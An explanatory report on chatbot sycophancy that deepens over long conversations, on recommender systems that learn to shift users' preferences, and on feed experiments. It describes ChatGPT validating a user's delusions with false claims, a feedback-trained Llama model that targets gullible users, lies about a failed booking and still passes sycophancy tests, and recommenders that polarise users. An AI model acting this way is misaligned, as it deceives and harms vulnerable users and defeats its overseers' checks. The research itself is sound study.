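OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in August, the month the Raines sued, explains that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that over a long one "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it may give an answthat the safeguards should have prevented.

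This failure differs from the one in Quinn's puzzle, where each step really is as small as it looks and the harm comes from adding them up. Here, the guarantee for single exchanges is itself false, because testers measured it on first exchanges and the hundredth is worse. If safeguards weaken this way, developers can test replies deep inside long conversations and train the model to behave there as it does at the start. Such tests will find nothing when each reply is harmless and only the total does harm, so that failure needs a different remedy.

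Researchers and the people who reviewed Brooks's log have suggested four mechanisms. The first is the length of the conversation. A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so as the conversation grows, more and more text can pull its replies away from the behavior it learned in safety training. If that training consisted mostly of short conversations, a very long one is also unlike most of the examples in it.

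The second is that the model's own earlier replies are part of that text. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who add to a scene instead of stopping it. Once ChatGPT had called Brooks's mathematics revolutionary, telling him to get some sleep would have been a break from the whole conversation up to then. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, told the Times that in long conversations chatbots can find it hard to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory.

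The third is memory across chats, which OpenAI had extended earlier in 2025. A user who opens a new conversation may expect a fresh start, but ChatGPT can use what it has stored from earlier ones. The Times noted that reports of delusional conversations seemed to increase around the time the feature appeared. This is weak evidence that memory contributed, because the number of users was growing quickly and GPT-4o had become more flattering at about the same time.

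The fourth possible explanation is training on users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that users complained, and the company withdrew it within days. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, said that the company optimises for users who come back regularly, not for hours of use. That would not be reassuring in the case of Ruth's assistant, because its lean brings her back. Training on approval could explain why a model flatters from the first message, but not why it gets worse as the conversation continues, unless the training also makes it more willing to follow the user's lead.

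A small experiment by the Times helps to separate these mechanisms. The reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passages of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's log and asked for the next reply. Wherever in the log the passage began, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthrough and encouraged him to eat. Neither model had any memory of Brooks or a very long context, so the effect requires neither. That points towards the second mechanism, perhaps helped by the fourth, as other companies also train on people's ratings. The second mechanism also fits how early the problem began, as ChatGPT was already assuring Brooks on the first night that he wasn't crazy.

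Controlled measurements also show that models, like users, can drift during a conversation. Geng and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after ten rounds of discussion and found substantial differences in their answers to moral dilemmas and in how they used software tools. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same tasks either in one complete instruction or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, largely because the models made early assumptions and failed to recover from them. The tasks, such as writing code, tested competence rather than safety, but a model that can't abandon a wrong guess about a program may also have trouble abandoning a wrong guess that a user is a genius.

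This decline is not inevitable. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, gave undesirable responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 conversations they studied, but they had too few to compare the two models. OpenAI also said it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations and looking for ways to make them work across several chats.

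### How common the problem is

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to PolitiFact. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

These are counts of people in difficulty, and they don't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Someone who tells a chatbot about a manic episode may have been ill for years, and may get good advice. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia. At that rate, 800 million people would include about 2.7 million with that illness alone. Rare conditions are also difficult to count automatically. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of healthy users, it would produce 400,000 false cases, nearly as many as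 the total for psychosis and mania. Moore and colleagues had to discard 38% of the messages their model had flagged as violent.

For *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for disempowerment potential. This is their term for the risk that a conversation will leave someone with a distorted picture of reality, with value judgements that are not their own, or acting against their own values. The potential was severe in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and it was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some of the severe cases resemble Brooks's, with Claude emphatically validating users' grandiose ideas about themselves or their beliefs that others were persecuting them.

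A rate per conversation can mislead in the same way as a rate per reply. If the risk were one in a thousand for everyone, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have a 26% chance of at least one severe case. But the risk is surely concentrated in some people, who would then have many. The researchers also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. A developer who trains on those ratings would reward the behaviour they warn about.

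Neither set of figures shows what chatbot use does to people over time. The best evidence on that is a four-week randomized trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

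The assigned conditions made fairly small differences. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to go with less dependence than open-ended ones. The voices at first seemed to do better than text on loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, which a test of only light use would have missed.

The amount of use was more clearly related to the outcomes. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for four weeks left people better or worse off than not using it.

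The trial also couldn't have detected delusional spirals. Participants exchanged a little over 300,000 messages, or about 300 each, while Brooks had more than 5,000 exchanges in three weeks. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a group of 981 would on average include fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania. A trial can therefore give reassuring results about typical users without testing rare, severe cases. A trial large enough to include many severe cases would be unethical if researchers expected the chatbot to cause them.

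### Cause, trigger or accompaniment

Psychiatrists disagree about what happened to people like Brooks, including whether they were ill. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of his log and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features", such as sleeplessness and grandiose plans. She considered his cannabis use significant because cannabis can cause psychosis, and she thought ChatGPT had made a small problem much worse. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble. His therapist, who began seeing him that July, after the episode had ended, told the Times that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional.

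Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The American diagnostic manual, as Moore and colleagues quote it, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that conflicting evidence doesn't change. Brooks doubted his belief throughout and abandoned it within an hour or so of getting a clear contrary answer, so by that standard it may have been a false belief with unusually strong support rather than a delusion. But he had held on to it despite his brother's disbelief and the silence of dozens of experts. Moore and colleagues avoid the popular term "AI psychosis" because psychosis also involves symptoms such as hallucinations and disorganised thought, and delusions can occur without them.

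The strongest claim, that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, comes mainly from the plaintiffs. In the petition behind the San Francisco Superior Court order, their lawyers state that ChatGPT and similar chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users. The evidence is thin because it consists largely of individual histories like Brooks's, with no earlier record of mental illness, and many people have no such record before their first episode of psychosis, whether or not they use a chatbot.

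There is more evidence for the view that chatbots trigger or worsen illness. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, searched a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful. Cognitive accounts of psychosis also offer a plausible explanation, in which an exaggerated idea hardens into a delusion when other people validate it instead of testing it against reality. Isolation makes this more likely, and someone who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day is isolated for most of the day. Milton describes Tom Millar, a former prison officer with post-traumatic stress disorder, who became convinced that he had found an equation linking his condition to quantum physics. A chatbot didn't cause his disorder, but it may have led him to this belief.

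The most sceptical position is that chatbots supply only the content of delusions, and that the people in Moore's study would have become deluded anyway, about something else. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time. A 1919 psychoanalytic paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had similar beliefs about radio and television. But a chatbot replies to its users and can adapt to what they have come to believe, which a radio could not do.

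Better evidence would come from counting new cases of psychosis among heavy chatbot users and among similar people who don't use chatbots. Changes to the models also offer natural experiments. If a company makes its chatbot markedly less sycophantic and hospitals then see fewer patients with chatbot-related delusions, with no fall in other psychoses, the chatbot was probably doing more than supplying the content of the delusions.

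We can judge whether a chatbot manipulated someone without knowing whether it caused their illness, at least if manipulation depends on how the influence works and not on what it does to the person. When ChatGPT told Brooks that it had cracked an encryption standard, it gave him a false reason to continue. The reason would have been false even if he had been certain to fall ill that May anyway.

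## Recommender systems that gain by changing what users want

A chatbot's developers may gain when its replies please someone like Allan Brooks. The owner of a recommender system, the software that picks the next video, post or product for each user, can also gain by changing what users like. People may click more once their tastes have changed than they would have otherwise. This can happen without anyone planning it if the system is trained to maximise clicks over a long enough period.

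Most recommenders repeatedly estimate how likely a user is to click on each item, show the items with the highest estimates, and correct the estimates based on what the user does. In a myopic system, training rewards only the click on the next recommendation. Reinforcement learning can instead reward total clicks over a series of recommendations, whose length is called the planning horizon. Platforms have good reason to lengthen this horizon, since clickbait gets the next click but drives people away later. But with a longer horizon, a recommendation can also raise the total by influencing the user's future clicks.

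### An example with two kinds of video

The numbers in this example are invented. A feed offers a user videos about cooking and videos about celebrity feuds. She clicks on the cooking videos 60% of the time. She clicks on the feud videos only 40% of the time at first, but each one that appears in her feed makes her 5 percentage points more likely to click on the next, until her click rate reaches 90%.

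A myopic system that knows these figures always shows cooking. A system that counts clicks over twenty recommendations shows feuds from the start.

| Recommendations | Expected clicks, all cooking | Expected clicks, all feuds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 12.00 | 15.25 |

Feuds pull ahead at the tenth recommendation, and no mixture of the two beats the better column. So with the same catalogue, user and definition of success, a system with a horizon of eight leaves her tastes alone, while one with a horizon of ten changes them. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with any one recommendation, because she can ignore every video and none changes her by more than 5 points. By the end she clicks on 90% of what she sees, so the service appears to know her well.

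A short planning horizon doesn't always protect her, because real systems show some items at random to learn what people like. Suppose the myopic system shows a feud at random in one recommendation in ten and otherwise shows whatever she is currently most likely to click on. After about 50 recommendations she has seen five feuds, her chance of clicking on one is 65%, and the system switches to feuds permanently. But if her interest in feuds drops by 5 points whenever she sees a cooking video (never below 40%), the switch takes about 83,000 recommendations on average. The outcome here depends as much on whether small influences fade as on the planning horizon.

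### Drift under every recommender

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a paper from DeepMind, models a single user's interest in each item as a number. A higher number makes a click more likely. After a click the number moves by a small fixed step, and after a showing without a click it moves by the same step in the opposite direction. Each item has its own step, and for some items the step is negative, so a click lowers the user's interest. The steps are at most 0.01 in size, so one showing changes the chance of a click by no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

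The researchers compared five recommenders, each of which showed the user five of 100 possible items per round for 5,000 rounds. The user's interests drifted towards extremes under all five. Drift was fastest with a recommender that knew which items had the largest steps, followed by one that knew the user's current interests. It was slower with two standard learning algorithms that balance new items against proven ones, and slowest with a recommender that chose at random. The feed quickly narrowed to about five items under every recommender except the random one.

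They also proved that under mild conditions, interest in any item that keeps appearing forever will go to an extreme, so a designer can only control how fast this happens. The result depends on those conditions. A linear version of the model has the same form as the recurrences at the start of this report, and in that version interest goes to an extreme in the amplifying case but not in the fading one.

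The best remedies were continued random exploration and a steady supply of new items. When the catalogue grew at a constant rate, the random recommender and the two learning algorithms stopped the drift, but the two recommenders with perfect knowledge did not. More accurate prediction therefore made the drift worse in this model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes real interests directly, so a platform would need a good proxy for them before it could look for this drift.

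A related simulation, *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), found that repeated rounds of recommendation amplified biases already in the data and made groups of users more alike. The amplification was stronger for women, who were a minority of the users and had given fewer ratings.

### When training is myopic but selection is not

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how rewarding a recommender only for the next click can fail to prevent this problem. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it later receives, for instance by changing its users. A system may have an incentive to cause such a shift but not act on it, because the benefit doesn't influence its training. The paper calls this a hidden incentive and warns that a seemingly harmless change to the training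 method might lead the system to start acting on it.

They tested this with a small game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but leaves the agent a full point worse off in the next. An agent trained only on the current round should defect, and with ordinary training it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still rewarded only for the current round, but those that happened to cooperate scored better and were kept. Agents trained with Q-learning, another common method, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any such selection.

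In a second experiment, they simulated a news site. Seeing an article on a topic raised a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training improved the accuracy of the recommender's click predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This happened only for recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that accuracy, population-based training changed interests less than ordinary training did. They tried rotating the learners among different groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

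A company may do something roughly similar when it trains each version of its feed on the next click and then, every few months, keeps the version with the most returning users. Although the training is myopic, the choice between versions depends on users' longer-term behavior, so a guarantee based on the training objective would not cover the effects of that choice.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define this behaviour precisely in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The twenty-step system in the video example meets this definition, because it would show cooking if interest in feuds always stayed at 40%.

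Their simulation had a news feed with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and each user received 30 recommendations. A strongly left-wing user clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on the others 10%. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more attached to their own side, a rule loosely based on studies of social media. The researchers trained a Q-learning system on five such users.

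The system spent roughly the first quarter of the series finding out what left-wing users liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the same with right-wing users, but with the two kinds of article swapped. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it kept to the user's initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with users who weren't in the training set.

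The gain in clicks was small. A simple alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then repeated whichever source had done best, got about as many clicks. Training still produced the polarising strategy each time the researchers repeated it. This makes it less likely that a company would notice such a strategy by its unusual profits.

The definition also covers a music service that plays unfamiliar jazz because the listener will probably come to like it. Objecting to the feuds but not the jazz requires a separate view about which changes in taste are acceptable.

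### Comparing users with what they would have become

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to give developers a standard they could calculate. They measured how far a recommender moved users from two sets of preferences they considered relatively safe, rather than defining which changes were bad. The first set is the preferences the user started with. The second, which they call natural preference shifts, is the preferences the user would have developed if the recommender had chosen items at random. They then asked how much the user would have enjoyed the same recommendations with each set of preferences.

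In their simulation, a taste is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender that moves them there can get more engagement. Users also adapt, moving towards tastes that fit what they expect to see. The researchers compared myopic and long-horizon systems, each trained either on engagement alone or on engagement plus the two safe measures, weighted equally.

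| System | Engagement at the time | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but with recommendations that the original users, on average, would not have enjoyed at all. The penalty largely fixed this problem. As expected, the penalised systems do well in the last two columns, because the researchers trained them on those measures. Their loss of engagement is more informative. The paper calls it slight, but for the long-horizon system it was about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

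A real platform can't directly observe its users' preferences. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on simulated histories of ten choices each, so that it could infer preferences from behaviour and predict how a new recommender would change them before it was deployed. The network ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the worst one, the unpenalised long-horizon system. Judged by users' initial preferences, that system's predicted score was 1.28 and its true score was −0.08.

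Penalties can also fail when the developer's model ignores changes in users' preferences. In that case, according to *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), adding a penalty for harmful content may make no difference to the best recommendations.

### Why the baseline is the hard part

Even without a recommender's influence, people's tastes change as people grow older, make new friends or have children. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the case of someone who takes up politics for reasons of their own. A system that treats the user's first-day tastes as correct will be penalised for following that change. Krueger and colleagues add that removing a system's incentive to change people differs from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. An incentive to keep people the same would also work against changes that come from good arguments.

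The random feed allows for change, but it isn't neutral either. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, it also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the engagement-driven systems. Its effect depends on what is in the catalogue.

In the video example, the judgment depends on the baseline, even though the recommendations and their effect on the user are the same in every case. By her tastes on the first day, twenty feuds are worth 8 clicks and twenty cooking videos 12, so the feuds are the worse choice under the baseline of initial preferences. Now suppose the baseline is the tastes she would have developed from a random feed. If that feed showed equal numbers of both, her interest in feuds would have grown anyway, and the twenty feuds would be worth about 12.7 clicks, more than the cooking videos. If only one video in ten were a feud, the twenty feuds would be worth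 8.95 clicks, and the cooking videos would again be the better choice.

A developer could choose a different comparison, such as a chronological feed or the user's life without the service. Each choice assumes something about how a person would have developed on their own, and data can't settle whether that assumption is right. If someone has used the service since childhood, there may be no fact about what they would have wanted without it.

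### Eight objectives, and a problem with each

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses a more general question. Standard methods train an AI system to maximise a reward that represents what a person wants, and they assume this reward stays fixed. The paper lets the reward depend on the person's cognitive state, meaning their preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. The developer must then decide which version of the person should judge the system's actions.

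Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates the first conspiracy video at −100. Once he believes in conspiracies, he rates each further one at 100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, as recommenders that maximise clicks effectively do, the best strategy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him. If it uses only Bob's initial ratings, it leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers measured his preferences, the same rule makes the system pull him back whenever he starts to doubt.

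Acting on a person's initial preferences can also turn the person against them. In a case adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would by then object.

Altogether the researchers compared eight objectives and found a problem with each.

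| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to make them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence scores well if they approve of it afterwards |
| The person at the start | Early preferences become locked in, or lead to outcomes like Derek's |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them do better than that, and unwanted influence remains possible |
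| The person at each moment, with no departure from that natural development | The best action is often to do nothing |
| The person at the next step only | Clickbait pays, and the system is less capable |
| One version that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| Every version the person could become, none of them worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

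Changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem. A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow influence less rewarding, as in the video example. But it also hides delayed harms, which is why YouTube explored longer horizons to reduce clickbait. The researchers consider simple cases in which a preference change is permanent. They prove that if the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run, a system that maximizes the sum of ratings given at the time will bring about the change once its horizon is long enough.

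Carroll and colleagues argue against the eight objectives with counterexamples, which don't prove that no good objective exists. They point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of this kind. They also observe that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. If the videos were about exercise, and Bob hated the first one and came to love the rest, many people would think the system had done him a favour. So whether the influence is acceptable depends on facts that the model leaves out, such as whether the videos gave Bob good reasons to change his mind. The accounts of manipulation from the start of this report rely on those facts.

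The strictest objective also needs a clear definition of what counts as doing nothing. For a feed, that might mean recommending nothing, but when Ruth asks her assistant about her sister, even not replying is a kind of answer.

### Training chatbots on users' approval

Most chatbots learn from paid raters, but companies also collect many free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training on this feedback. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds.

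They tested the model in four settings, and its behavior changed within a few rounds in all of them. When users wanted encouragement for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, the model gave it. When users wanted to book a trip and the booking tool failed, which they couldn't see, it claimed the booking had succeeded. When users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, it left out the risks. When they asked loaded political questions, it agreed with extreme views.

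The most worrying result came from the first setting, where only 2% of the users were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The researchers gave those users a background that suggested gullibility or dependence. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged only them, and gave the other 98% suitable advice. It learned to do this even when the background didn't mention gullibility. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two with vulnerable users and would have a 13% chance of finding none. The model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

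Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the first setting but improved the model's test scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This fits the earlier discussion of thresholds, which predicted that if only single replies are checked, training will lead the model to whatever behaviour the check lets through.

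The conversations had only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase. The influence therefore accumulated in the model, over rounds of training on many users, rather than in any one person. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot would learn a year-long strategy like the one Ruth's assistant seems to follow, but the researchers expect that risk to grow as long-horizon training improves.

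No real users took part in the simulation, partly for ethical reasons. But in the Anthropic study described earlier, real users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. This makes the simulation's starting point more plausible, though it doesn't show that training on such ratings would lead to the same targeting.

### Simulated users obey their authors

The main objection to all this work is that the simulated people change because they were programmed to, as the researchers acknowledge. Krueger and colleagues say that users drift in their news site "by construction", and that their point is how much the training method adds to the drift. Carroll and colleagues chose their 2022 setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their rule for polarisation greatly simplified. If articles from the other side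 made people more moderate instead of more polarised, showing those articles would lose clicks both now and later, and the system would have no reason to show them.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses a different rule. Its simulated users choose according to their own preferences, so they choose extreme content only if they already like it, and the more extreme a topic is, the fewer users value it. In Jiang's model, users can come to like an item after choosing it, because for about half of the items each click raises the user's interest, however low it was at first.

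The simulations show that if recommendations can change people in a way that gets more clicks, ordinary training methods will learn to do so, even when the gain is small and sometimes when the training is nominally myopic. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much real recommendations change real people, which the simulations don't measure. In the video example, each feud video raised the user's interest by 5 points, and changing her produced a higher total from the tenth recommendation. With 1 point per video, the totals would be level only after 41 recommendations, and with a tenth of a point only after 401. If her interest levelled off anywhere below 60%, changing her would never produce a higher total. Measuring how much recommendations change real people requires experiments that randomly vary their feeds.

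## Field experiments on social media feeds

To test whether real users drift as the simulated ones did, researchers have changed what people see on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit, or on a copy of YouTube, and then asked about their political opinions. Many of these studies measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Participants rate each party from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer", so someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60 points. Researchers also report effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average person past about 4% of the population.

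### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In autumn 2020, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a set of experiments with volunteers. The first results appeared in July 2023. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that showed some participants less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. The experiment included 23,377 people and ran from 24 September to 23 December. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw (143 views on a typical day) and 36.2% of what the treated group saw (92 views).

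The intervention did not detectably change any of eight measures of political attitudes. Seven of the eight estimates were 0.03 standard deviations or smaller, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. These estimates are precise, but the intervention was fairly mild. Political posts make up only about 7% of what a typical user sees on Facebook, and posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced more of the like-minded posts than those from opposing sources did. Participants also clicked on, liked and commented on the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate.

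Another experiment showed users the newest posts first instead of an algorithmic selection. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), they spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Scimex, a science news service, reports that this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, and reduced participants' knowledge of the news. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarization.

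Critics later argued that the control group had not seen Facebook's usual feed. After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, which, they said, reduced the amount of harmful content in the algorithmic feed. If so, the chronological-feed experiment couldn't show how Facebook's normal algorithm compares with a chronological feed, and switching removed less harmful content from users' feeds than it would have in another year. The objection matters less for the experiment on like-minded sources, because those sources' share of the control group's feed stayed stable throughout.

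### Twenty-three minutes of recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose another from four recommendations, up to four times. A balanced system recommended two videos that took the same side as the one they had just watched, while a slanted system recommended three. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

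The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely moved their opinions. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who got balanced ones. Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They found two clear effects on opinion, both in the third experiment, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative.

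The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which videos become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence that either escalated or stayed equally extreme. Escalation made no detectable difference. Moderates' views did shift a little depending on whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the content could persuade people.

Participants did all of this in one sitting and answered the final questions immediately afterwards, so the experiments do not show how long the small shifts lasted or whether a second session would have added to them.

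### Moving hostile posts up and down

A browser extension lets researchers change a feed without the platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, later published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension showed people either more or fewer of them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) puts the experiment's effect on the thermometer gap at 2.1 points. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the effect equals about three and a half years of the national trend.

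Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit at once, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. They compared ordinary feeds with five alternatives. For example, one ranked constructive posts higher, another also ranked hostile posts lower, and a third added news from 95 credible and ideologically varied outlets. When pooled, the alternatives reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and the thermometer gap by 1.5 points. People with the alternative feeds spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media.

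The evidence for that reduction is suggestive. The researchers had planned ten main outcomes, and even if none of them had changed, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. Estimated polarization was lower under all five alternatives, but they shared a control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted every comparison in the same direction. Still, the result resembles the earlier one on X and that of an experiment by Levy, who asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side and found a reduction of 0.96 points. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, where the same changes might have had a larger effect.

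### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that added posts from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Before the study, 76% had used the algorithmic feed. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed and one on switching the other way. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

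| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

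Apart from the last row, all the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, while none of the effects of switching it off were. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer posts from news organisations. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in chronological feeds and 11% in algorithmic ones.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off comes from the accounts people follow. Users who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. They would keep seeing those posts if they switched the algorithm off again. This is a simple form of feedback, in which a user reads a recommended post, follows its author, and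 has a different feed from then on.

The researchers conclude that the algorithm's influence persists, but they didn't switch the newly exposed users back and question them again. They infer persistence from users who started with the algorithm and whose opinions stayed the same after they lost it. Those users may differ from people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that traits such as a desire for control could explain some of it. The comparison that found an effect included 1,206 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The plausible range for all opinions combined is 0.04 to 0.21.

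### Audits with automated accounts

Some researchers study feeds with automated accounts instead of real users. They give each account a viewing history and record what the platform recommends. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts posing as users aged 22 to 25, each with an assigned political leaning. TikTok plays videos automatically, so the researchers had to collect recommendations without triggering a "watch" that could train the system further.

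Audits of YouTube disagree. According to Liu and colleagues, Haroon and others used 100,000 accounts and concluded that YouTube steered right-wing users towards extreme videos, although the videos became only slightly more extreme over a sequence. Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube's Filter Bubble Problem is Worse for Fox News Viewers* found that YouTube kept serving accounts videos with the same slant, especially accounts that watched Fox News.

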